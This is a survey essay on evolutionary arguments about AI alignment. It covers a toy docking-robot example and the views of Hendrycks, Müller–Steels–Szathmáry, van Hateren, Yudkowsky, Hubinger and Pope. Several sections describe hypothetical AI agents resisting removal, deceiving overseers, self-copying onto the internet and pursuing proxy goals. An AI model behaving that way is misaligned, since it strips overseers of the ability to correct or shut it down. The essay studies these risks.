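# Whether evolved artificial agents would accept or reject the goals of their designers

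## What evolved agents are and what accepting a goal means

In artificial evolution, a designer starts with a population of candidate programs or robots, scores each one on a task, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the process. An evolved agent is an artificial agent whose behaviour comes from this repeated copying, variation and selection, and which nobody wrote line by line. Engineers have evolved robot controllers since the early 1990s, and researchers now use similar methods to search for better prompts and models for generative AI.

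The designer in such a process only chooses among results, so it is an open question whether the agents will do what the designer wanted. Some writers expect evolved agents to pursue their own survival and copying in ways that harm everyone else. Others expect them to pursue something that was merely correlated with success during selection. More hopeful writers argue that breeding makes agents tame, as it did with dogs and cattle. Still others think the comparison with animals is misleading, since people design AI systems and need not give them an animal's drives. These writers disagree partly about how evolution works and partly about what "doing what the designer wanted" means, and a very small example helps with both questions.

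### A run with six robots

Suppose a designer wants two-wheeled robots that find a charging dock in a walled arena and recharge. The dock has a lamp above it and grips any robot that drives onto it. Each robot has a light sensor on its left and right sides.

The controller, the program that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds, has two adjustable numbers, or weights. The crossed weight *c* feeds each sensor's reading to the wheel on the opposite side, and the straight weight *s* feeds it to the wheel on the same side. If *L* and *R* are the brightness on the left and the right, and *v* is a fixed base speed, then:

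right wheel = *v* + *cL* + *sR*

left wheel = *v* + *cR* + *sL*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (*c* − *s*)(*L* − *R*). When the lamp is on the left, *L* is larger than *R*, so a robot with *c* larger than *s* runs its right wheel faster and turns left, towards the lamp. If *s* is larger than *c*, it turns away. The designer does not need to know this algebra.

The two weights are the robot's genome. A computer fills six genomes with random numbers, gives each robot 100 seconds in the arena and records how many seconds it spends charging. The designer uses this measure, called the fitness function, to decide which agents to copy. The figures below are invented, but the procedure is standard.

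| Robot | Origin | *c* | *s* | *c* − *s* | Seconds charging | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | random | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 3 |
| C | random | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
| E | random | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 21 | 3 |
| F | random | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| B (again) | exact copy of B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
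| B1 | B, *c* changed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 41 | 3 |
| B2 | B, *s* changed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17 | 0 |
| E (again) | exact copy of E | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 21 | 0 |
| E1 | E, *s* changed | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 36 | 3 |
| E2 | E, *c* changed | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 0 |

The program keeps the two best robots of the first six, B and E, and copies each three times. It leaves one copy of each unchanged and mutates the other two by adding a random amount to one weight. Two of the four mutations make the robot worse and two make it better, and the average score rises from 12 to 26. B1 and E1 are the next parents. The program could also mix them, taking *c* from B1 and *s* from E1. The child would have weights of 0.9 and −0.4, and the difference of 1.3 would be larger than any robot has had so far. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues describe the same two operations, mutation of one parent and recombination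 of two, in *Robot Evolution* (2021). There the operations act on the robot's "genotype", a specification sheet that serves as its DNA.

Real runs are bigger and slower. The genome usually holds the connection weights of a neural network. Most evolution takes place in simulation, and engineers then load the finished controller onto a physical robot (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016, *Evolutionary Robotics*). In the 1990s, the pioneers Floreano and Mondada instead evolved navigation and homing directly on a small wheeled robot called Khepera, and a successful controller took up to ten days of continuous evolution.

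### Why code can evolve

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change by natural selection.

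The six robots meet the conditions. Their weights differ, B leaves three copies while A leaves none, and descendants inherit good scores along with the weights that produced them. B's three descendants average 29 seconds and E's average 23, compared with 12 for the random starters. If the program drew new random weights every round, there would be no heredity, and the average would stay near 12 however strictly the designer selected.

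Lewontin remarked that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, such as genes, and that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through Mendelian, cytoplasmic or cultural means. He cited test-tube experiments by Spiegelman's group in which bare RNA molecules evolved with the help of a copying enzyme. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. By the same reasoning, a file on a disk can evolve, since a computer copies it exactly except where the program specifies a change. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes further and argues that evolutionary forces will influence which commercial AI systems people copy and which they abandon.

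Self-copying alone is not enough for evolution. Eiben and colleagues mention a machine from 2005, made of modular cubes, that could build a replica of itself. It did not evolve because every replica was identical, which left no variation for selection to act on.

### Goals, scores and copies

In the dock arena, "the goal" of an evolved agent could refer to at least four different things, though people often speak as if there were only one.

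The designer's goal is that robots should recharge when they need to, wherever the dock is. The fitness function measures only how many seconds a robot spends on the dock, in this arena, within 100 seconds. A robot that sits on the dock with a full battery and blocks the others therefore gets an excellent score. A badly chosen function can also reward moving in the wrong direction, as in Silva and colleagues' example of a maze where the score is closeness to the exit. Similarly, if a wall stood between the robots and the dock, and robots were scored by how close to the dock they finished, a robot pressed against the near side of the wall would beat one that had started to go round. Eiben and colleagues worry about the same gap between goal and fitness function on a larger scale, where robots might cut up car tyres because their task needs rubber.

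Reproductive fitness is the number of copies an agent actually leaves. It usually follows the score, but only loosely. For example, B and E each leave three copies, although B scored 30 and E scored 21. If a bug in the copying program wrote A's weights over all the other robots' weights, A would be the fittest of the six in this sense, even with a score of zero.

An agent's goal is whatever its behaviour steers towards, including in situations where it was never selected. We can find B1's goal by moving the lamp to a far corner and leaving the dock in the dark. B1 drives to the lamp. In every earlier trial the lamp stood over the dock, so steering to the light and steering to the dock got the same score, and selection did not favour either one. The lamp was a proxy, something that accompanied success during selection and that the agent pursues in place of the designer's goal. "Goal" here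 describes the direction of behaviour and does not imply that the robot wishes or feels anything.

### What it means to accept a goal

An agent can accept its designer's goal to different degrees. *Performance* means that the agent does the task in the conditions where it was selected. *Generalisation* means that it also does the task in new conditions. *Correctability* means that it does not act to stop the designer from switching it off, changing its weights, replacing it or giving it another task.

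Robot A performs badly, while B1 performs well but fails to generalise when the lamp moves. Failures of generalisation are common in evolutionary robotics. One kind, called the reality gap, occurs when a controller that works in simulation does not work on the physical robot. This is not considered rebellion, because it results from differences between the simulator and the real world, such as how the wheels slip.

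Evidence that an agent is competent is not evidence that it is correctable. An agent can be bad at its task and still be correctable. A technician can easily pick up A and rewrite its weights, for example. The worrying case is the reverse, an agent that finds the dock in any arena and also keeps the technician from reaching the switch.

If the technician reaches in to remove B1, the robot may turn away from the hand, but it is responding only to light. A hand coming from the left shades the left sensor, and the robot turns right, toward the brighter side. A sheet of cardboard would have the same effect, and a hand that cast no shadow would have none. If the technician cut the power by radio, the robot would do nothing to prevent it. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reserves the word "agency" for beings that pursue goals they have set autonomously, as opposed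 to things that merely react. By that standard, B1's two-weight controller has no agency, and "defiance" is the wrong word for anything it does.

Defiance in a stronger sense would require an agent to respond to correction as such, treating a reaching hand, a radio signal and an edit to its file as versions of one threat. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and receives the results, can at least read a message announcing that it will be replaced. In a middle case, technicians might often pull robots out in mid-trial. Robots that swerved from shadows would then spend more seconds on the dock and leave more copies, and after enough generations the population would be hard to catch. Those robots would lack correctability even though they understood nothing about technicians.

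### Breeders and ecosystems

Lewontin's conditions can be met whether some variants leave more descendants because a person chose them or because they obtained more resources, but the difference matters greatly for control. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper in the journal PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Maarten Boudry, in his essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in the magazine Quillette, compares this distinction to the one he had drawn earlier with Friederich between domestication and blind evolution.

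The six robots live under breeder selection. The arena would become an ecosystem if each controller could copy itself into any robot it touched and the designer's copying program were removed. Charging would still matter, because a robot with a flat battery can't move to reach the others. But a controller that charged briefly and then chased other robots would spread faster than one that waited on the dock. The designer could still record seconds of charging, but they would no longer determine which controllers were copied. Agents that were once under breeder selection and now reproduce outside human control are called feral.

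Almost all evolved robots so far belong on the breeder side. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) points out that people in evolutionary robotics design by hand the thing that gets copied. Evolved agents can still escape their breeders' control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the PNAS paper by one of its authors' institutes, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction but complain that nobody has put it in a form regulators could measure.

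### Butler, Čapek and Turing

The question is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He suggested that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants, which is in effect selection by breeders. He expected machines to surpass humans and to be free of jealousy and avarice. They would probably treat people kindly, he thought, because they would depend on people to build their young. But he added that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs, since people had an interest in that happening, and this would weaken the reason for kindness. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

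Neither Butler nor his contemporaries settled on one answer. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he described machines evolving into something like parasites on their makers, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines. The same history describes a talk from about 1867 in which the future economist Alfred Marshall imagined machines that made slightly varying copies of themselves. Marshall thought natural selection might give them sympathy and moral character.

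Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are made in a factory, and their designer has removed every want that does not contribute to work, but they still revolt. One of the scientists confesses that he secretly made a few hundred of them more human, and especially more irritable. The company's business manager answers that this is one robot in a million and blames the number sold. The humans had thought themselves safe because they alone held the formula for making robots, but this monopoly does not prevent the revolt. By the time they try to bargain with the formula, the manuscript has been burned. The robots kill nearly everyone and then start to die out, since they cannot reproduce or make more robots without the formula, and the last man alive tells them they must "breed like animals".

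Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" rather than programming an adult mind. An experimenter would teach the machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a mutation to repair it.

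Turing also saw that a teacher can convey little by reward and punishment alone, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A similar limit applies in the dock arena. There are 15 ways to pick two robots out of six, so each round of selection conveys less than four bits about what the designer wants, and none of that information concerns arenas with the lamp somewhere else. Turing's remedy was to also give the machine orders in a language.

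He accepted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise the same difficulty in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge the systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The designer of a robot with two weights can subtract *s* from *c* to work out what it will do when the lamp moves, but no such calculation is available for a network with billions of weights.

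## The view that evolved agents would be selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, predicts that selection could lead AI agents to put their own survival and copying first, at people's expense, even if nobody designed them to do so. He introduces the prediction with the example of male lions, which often kill cubs that other males have fathered because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A lion that cared for every cub alike would leave fewer of his own, and his genes would become rarer. Biologists call the killing selfish because it increases the number of the lion's descendants, whatever he feels or intends.

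The prediction rests on two premises: that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential agents will be selfish even if some developers are careful, because careful developers' agents have to compete with everyone else's.

### What competition rewards

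Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. Agents will vary because a military, a company and a private user want different things from them. They will inherit traits, in a loose sense, whenever developers adjust an existing model, train a new one to imitate it, or reuse its architecture and training data. Some agents will also spread more than others.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a formula for how a trait changes over generations, because nothing in it is specific to biology. Let *z* be some trait of an agent, such as how hard it is to remove, and let *w* be the number of successors the agent leaves. Then:

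change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of successors, E is an average over all the agents, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an agent and its successors, which a mutation or an engineer's repair might cause. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The equation holds for farmed cows as well as wild lions, so it cannot by itself show that agents will become selfish. That depends on whether selfish agents leave more successors than others, and on whether engineers undo the change.

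Hendrycks offers web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Browsers varied, each version resembled the one before, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals. Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. In this case, selection mostly gave people better browsers.

Hendrycks therefore needs to explain why selfish agents would do well. Agents may spread because they are useful, which suits their users. But they may also spread because they only appear useful and tell people what they want to hear, because they have acquired money and influence, or because they are hard to switch off.

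A hypothetical example shows how the last of these could work. Two office assistants do equally good work, but one is easy to remove and the other has become entangled with the payroll, the calendar and the door locks. Each month, offices drop 10 percent of the plain assistants and 5 percent of the entangled ones, and vendors replace them with copies of both kinds in proportion to how many of each remain. The ratio of entangled to plain assistants therefore grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each month. If one assistant in a hundred is entangled at the start, the ratio is 1 to 99, and half of the assistants will be entangled after 85 months, because (0.95/0.90)⁸⁵ is about 99. This can happen even if customers don't prefer entangled assistants and the assistants don't want to survive.

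These figures are invented, and small changes to them would change the result. If each round took a week instead of a month, entangled assistants would reach half the population in less than two years. But if vendors responded to complaints by making a little under half as many new copies per installed assistant of the entangled version as of the plain one, the entangled version would lose its advantage.

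Moral constraints could also be a handicap. An agent with the rule "never break the law" gives up every opportunity that involves breaking it, while one with the rule "don't get caught" can still take some of them. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better in general, even if it rarely breaks the law. Companies might check their agents' work closely at first, drop the checks after months without a correction, and then give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refused to do this would lose ground to its competitors.

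Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will end up with agents that resist removal, since AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

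### Why animal altruism might not extend to people

Selection has produced animals that help others as well as lions that kill cubs. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives looking after the queen and her larvae. If evolution can produce such behaviour in animals, it might also produce AI agents that help people. Hendrycks replies that each mechanism behind animal altruism works only under certain conditions, which people and advanced AI agents would not meet.

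Kinship is the clearest case. A gazelle that warns its herd about a lion puts itself in danger, but a gene for giving the warning can spread if enough of the gazelles it saves carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads when the benefit to relatives, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the argument does not depend on it. People carry none of an agent's code, so saving a person does not save copies of whatever made the agent helpful. Hendrycks adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows. Kinship could even make matters worse for people. Two copies of the same model are as alike as identical twins, so selection could favour an agent that sacrificed itself for its copies and gave no weight to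 people.

Reciprocity does not require relatedness. An agent can gain by helping someone who is likely to return the favour, or by earning a reputation that makes others willing to help it. At present people have much to offer AI agents, including electricity, chips, money and permission to run. Hendrycks thinks this would protect people only while they remained useful. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. Highly capable AIs might likewise trade favours and track reputations among themselves, and leave people out.

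An unequal partnership can still last if each side needs the other. Most reef-building corals contain algae that give the coral up to 90 percent of the organic material they make, and the coral gives the algae shelter and chemicals they need. Hendrycks suggests that designers could try to create a similar dependence by building AIs that cannot function properly unless people are doing well. But a variant without this requirement would have one less constraint, so selection would tend to remove the requirement.

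Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would defeat most other tribes. This would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks expects the AI-only groups to do better once people add nothing to a group's performance. Group selection can also make relations between groups more violent. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop but merciless towards outsiders.

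One arrangement could tie the reproductive interests of people and AIs together. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers what would happen if children inherited the interactions with AI devices that affected their parents' fitness. Parents' devices would transfer their algorithms to their children's devices. An algorithm that helped a family raise children would then run on more devices in the next generation, and one that harmed the family would tend to disappear with it. Mitochondria, which live inside animal cells and descend from free-living bacteria, depend on their hosts' reproduction in much this way, because they pass from mother to child. Commercial AI spreads differently, because a company can send a model to a million new customers in a day, whether or not its earlier customers' children did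 well.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent agents would discover that harming people is wrong. This would require that reason can find moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that agents act on them. Any of these conditions could fail. An agent might conclude, for example, that it should maximise the total pleasure in the world, and that digital minds produce more pleasure than people do with the same space and energy.

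### Evolvable AI

In Hendrycks's account, companies and customers do most of the early selecting. *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, puts more weight on the possibility that people will lose control over how AI systems are copied. Its authors are Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve.

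Several current techniques move AI in this direction. Besides evolving prompts and models, developers work on systems that improve their own learning rules, reward themselves or deploy themselves. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on benchmarks. As the agents get better at coding, they can also get better at producing their successors. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry quotes the PNAS paper's account of the machine and points out that people still set its benchmarks, which makes it a case of breeder selection.

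Outside the laboratory, agents have started to manage bank accounts and buy goods. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, warns that agents can also copy themselves, launch themselves on the internet and produce variants that may work better than the original. Müller and colleagues, in a July 2026 reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it could lead to ecosystem selection.

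An agent would not need human-level intelligence to take that route. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, even though it has no brain. The agent would not need to be hostile to people either. Computers and people depend on some of the same resources, so a program that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Müller and colleagues therefore think that a more important threshold than human-level AI may be the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity.

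Intelligence would still make the agents harder to control. Farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the cattle or maize escape human control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also help an agent deceive people or get round restrictions. Müller and colleagues argue that the long success of animal breeding is not very reassuring for this reason.

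They also doubt that one group of people will make all the choices. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to download. In passages that Boudry quotes, they describe selection acting at several stages. The company that trains a model may favour docility, while a platform that uses it favours engagement and a criminal favours the ability to attack computers. A later stage could therefore bring back traits that an earlier one had removed. Boudry objects that a criminal who selects for harmful traits is still a breeder. This is correct, and it matters for the argument because an agent can harm people on a criminal's behalf without being selfish.

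Once AI agents could evolve, they might evolve much faster than animals do, because they could pass on what they had learned. What a dog learns does not enter its genes. The docking robots in the earlier example relied on random mutations, two of which made them worse. A robot that could adjust its weights while driving and copy them into its offspring would give the next generation a better start. A robot that could also work out why it turned towards the lamp could increase the crossed weight deliberately.

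Borrowing code would further speed up the evolution of AI agents. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of evolving them. Similarly, an AI agent able to search a public code library could add a routine it lacked to its own program, even if the routine came from a different kind of system.

Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime. This pace seems more realistic for prompts and small programs than for large models, which can take months to train. Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI would replace or dominate humans. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years of life. But speed does not determine the direction of change. If obedient agents left the most copies, faster evolution would make agents obedient sooner.

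### Goals of an agent's own

A different argument for a similar conclusion concerns what an artificial agent would need to have goals of its own. It begins with the symbol grounding problem. The word "tree" in a computer program refers to trees because people interpret it that way, and it is not obvious how the word could mean anything to the program itself. Van Hateren (2015) proposes in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* that living things solved this problem through reproduction.

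On this theory, every organism has a true expected rate of reproduction, *f*<sub>true</sub>, which depends on its structure and surroundings. It also has an internal estimate of that rate, *f*<sub>est</sub>, spread across its body and behaviour. The estimate controls how much the organism changes at random. This variability is roughly proportional to 1/*f*<sub>est</sub>, so the organism changes little when the estimate is high and tries many changes when it is low. Most of these changes fail, but the rare successful variant can multiply exponentially and make up for the failures. In earlier simulations, van Hateren found that this mechanism works both across generations and within an agent's lifetime.

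Organisms whose estimates were unrelated to their actual prospects would have died out. In van Hateren's view, the estimate is therefore *about* the true rate, and other internal states get their meaning from how they contribute to the estimate. A state can mean "danger", for instance, because it lowers the estimate in situations that threaten reproduction. Raising *f*<sub>est</sub> is the organism's ultimate goal, and all its other goals serve that one.

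This creates a dilemma for the designer of such an agent. If the agent reproduces by itself and forms goals in this way, its goals will be its own but also independent of people's. The designer might have wanted a robot that moves fast, but speed would be only a means to reproduction, and the robot could abandon it when something else worked better. Successful robots would occasionally multiply into a plague and compete with people for resources. If the designer instead controls reproduction and rewards only speed, the robots may serve human purposes well, but their goals and symbols will be "parasitic" on the designer's, and nothing will have meaning for the robots themselves.

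Giving a self-reproducing agent an internal estimate of something harmless, such as its own speed, would not reliably prevent selfishness, because this estimate (*g*<sub>est</sub>) can change like any other part of the agent. If a mutation makes an agent care slightly less about speed and slightly more about whatever gets it copied, that agent will leave more descendants, and over many generations *g*<sub>est</sub> will turn into *f*<sub>est</sub>. Van Hateren expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires the freedom to revise one's goals. Designers might be able to protect *g*<sub>est</sub> from change, but he does not know whether such protection could last.

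Hendrycks describes a similar process among AIs that can edit their own values. Agents that valued anything besides their own spread would lose to agents that did not, so the survivors would converge on fitness as their main goal. Hendrycks is therefore less worried than some earlier writers about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, because an agent with such an obsession would do badly against rivals without it.

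Many philosophers would reject the idea that meaning has to come from reproduction, and an agent could be dangerous even if nothing meant anything to it. But the argument about drift doesn't depend on this theory of meaning, only on a goal that varies, passes to offspring and affects how many copies an agent leaves. Van Hateren's claim that intelligence would speed up the drift has less support, because it comes from reasoning and not from the simulations.

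When people control reproduction, *f*<sub>true</sub> depends on what they choose to copy, so an agent's goals would instead drift towards whatever wins their approval. Van Hateren accepts that farmers can keep animals reproducing for human purposes, but expects that agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols would resist such treatment and perhaps sabotage it.

### Where the argument is conditional

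According to Hendrycks, natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, and only its intensity is uncertain. The pressure will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, or if companies and countries compete fiercely, though Hendrycks allows that unprecedented international coordination could prevent it. But a plant breeder can also select intensely, from many varieties and in competition with other breeders, without producing a selfish plant, so the claim that selection would favor selfishness needs a separate argument.

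In its statement, KVAB explicitly ties evolutionary biology's prediction of selfish behaviour to evolution "in the wild". It considers evolution inside a well-defined "sandbox", where people set limits and pick the winners, a good way to find solutions that nobody would have thought of. Even critics of the argument such as Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, mainly dispute whether AI is close to evolving in the wild, since they regard present systems as domesticated.

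The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that human preferences will stop determining which agents get copied. If they continue to determine this, the failure of kinship, reciprocity and group selection matters much less. A farmer decides whether a cow breeds, even though the cow is not closely related to the farmer and has no sense of obligation. Hendrycks supports the premise partly with a feedback loop, in which selfish agents weaken human control and weaker control lets more selfish agents spread. This loop could make an existing problem much worse, but something else has to start the problem.

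Self-copying programs that escape onto the internet could start this process, but the entangled office assistants could too. Customers in that example removed assistants less often when removal was expensive, even though no program had escaped and the customers kept the legal right to remove any of them. Companies could look for this effect in their own records by checking whether the agents that are hardest to replace leave the most successors, after accounting for how well they work.

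## The view that evolved agents pursue substitutes for their designers' goals

Hendrycks's prediction depends on people losing control over which agents get copied. A separate argument, which applies even if people keep that control, is that selecting for X produces agents that achieve X in the conditions of selection but may be pursuing a proxy. For example, the designer of the docking robots picked every parent, yet B1 still drove to the lamp when the dock was in the dark.

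An agent like this need not be selfish, since steering to a lamp doesn't help B1 survive. It could still do a lot of harm if it were highly capable and its designer had mistaken the substitute for the goal.

### Why people use contraception

Human beings are the standard example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people try to leave as many as they can, for example by donating to sperm banks whenever possible. They want other things, such as sweet food, sex and status. For most of human history these things tended to go along with having surviving children, because sugar came in nourishing fruit and sex often led to pregnancy. Soft drinks and contraception have since weakened both connections, but people still want sugar and sex.

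Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, uses this case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that natural selection applied a simple, exact criterion, reproductive success, for a very long time without producing minds that pursue it. People did not abandon reproduction as soon as they took up farming, and the mismatch became obvious only much later, when technology developed far faster than natural selection could respond. Yudkowsky infers that an AI might similarly seem to share its designer's goal until its abilities grew quickly. Writers on AI safety call such a jump a "sharp left turn" if the system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not.

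Evan Hubinger and four colleagues generalized the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call the process that produces an agent the "base optimizer" and its criterion the "base objective". Sometimes the agent is an optimizer too, meaning that it searches through possible plans for one that does well by its own criterion. They call this criterion the "mesa-objective", and the problem of making it match the base objective "inner alignment". A plant growing towards the light does not compare plans, and neither does B1. People do, so someone who wants sex without children can work out how to get it, which is why contraception was such a consequential invention.

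Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection would tend to favor substitutes. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so a brain that aimed to spread its genes would have needed a built-in description of what genes are. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they are closely tied to sensory input. Substitutes are also quicker to use. A baby that cared only about its genetic fitness would have to calculate how stubbing its toe affected its expected number of descendants before it knew whether to avoid doing it again.

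### Agents that inherit their tastes

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) simulated creatures on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Creatures that collected enough energy reproduced. Ackley and Littman did not score the creatures, so this was ecosystem selection, and the creatures had no designer's goal to depart from.

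Each creature inherited two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated how good its current situation was. When the evaluation rose from one moment to the next, a learning rule made the creature more likely to repeat its last action in similar situations, and when it fell, less likely. Learning could change the action network but not the evaluation network, so each creature learned to seek situations that its inherited evaluation network rated highly.

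Populations that both learned and evolved did better than populations that did only one. Selection could not correct individual moves, but it could favour creatures whose tastes led them to learn useful ones. The evaluation network did not have to represent offspring, because a taste for plants was enough, provided that creatures that ate plants went on to reproduce.

Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond their original time limit. Gradually, behaviour that early members had to learn became part of the action network that later members inherited. A creature that approached plants from birth could survive even if its evaluation network had stopped favouring plants, so mutations in the evaluation network could build up. Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding. It is a problem for any designer who selects agents by their behaviour, because the agents' goals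 could change for many generations before their behaviour did.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) asked what a designer should reward a learning agent for. Let *h* be everything that happens to the agent in its lifetime, and let *F*(*h*) be the designer's measure of how well that lifetime went. The agent learns from a reward *r*, which the designer may choose freely. The best reward is:

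*r*\* = the *r* for which an agent that learns from *r* has the highest average *F*(*h*)

The average covers all the environments that the agent might face. If the agent already knows how to get food, *r*\* is just *F*, and a designer who wants fed agents should reward them for being fed. But *r*\* can differ from *F* when the agent has to find out how to get food in a limited time.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a small grid with two boxes. When it opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat from it only during that step. The box then opens fully and has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. The agent lives for 10,000 steps, but in one version the boxes contain food only in the second half. The designer judges the agent by how often it eats.

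An agent that knows what to do and stays beside one box needs about 12 steps per meal: one to open the box, one to eat and about ten to wait for the box to close. If only eating earns a reward, the agent has no reason to learn anything about boxes in the first 5,000 steps, before food appears. It must then discover by chance that it has to open a box and eat at once. If this takes 1,500 steps, it has 3,500 left, enough for about 290 meals. Now suppose that a meal earns a reward of 1 and opening a box earns a bonus of 0.1. An agent with these rewards spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so when food arrives it only has to learn to eat at once. If that takes 100 steps, it gets about 410 meals. The reward sizes and learning times here are invented, but Singh and colleagues found the same effect when they searched through possible rewards. The best ones encouraged agents to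 open boxes, although this did not count towards the designer's measure.

The substitute goal in this example raises the score, so a search for high scores will tend to find it, but it causes trouble when the world changes. If the second agent were moved to a place where the boxes are always empty but a distant bowl provides a meal every 60 steps, it could earn 1 from the bowl in that time, or 0.5 by opening an empty box five times, so it would do better by going to the bowl. If the bonus for opening a box had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, the empty box would earn it 1.5, and an agent that had learned to get as much reward as possible would stay at the box and starve. In the original world, both bonuses lead a fully trained agent to open boxes and eat, so the designer could not tell from the number of meals which bonus was safer.

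### Does the human case carry over to AI?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that people care about things other than their genetic fitness, but they disagree about whether this is evidence about AI. The human case shows at least that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selects for. But humans are only one species, so their case does not show how often this happens.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution never had the access to human values that developers have to an AI's values. Genes shape how a brain learns and what it finds pleasant or painful, and the brain then acquires its values from experience. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time, and death wipes out most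 of what the brain learned. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection had no variation to act on.

AI developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This changes the network that will later act, whereas evolution changes the genes that will build one. Developers can also put the ideas they care about into the training data. Pope concludes that a person's upbringing is a better guide to AI training than human evolution is.

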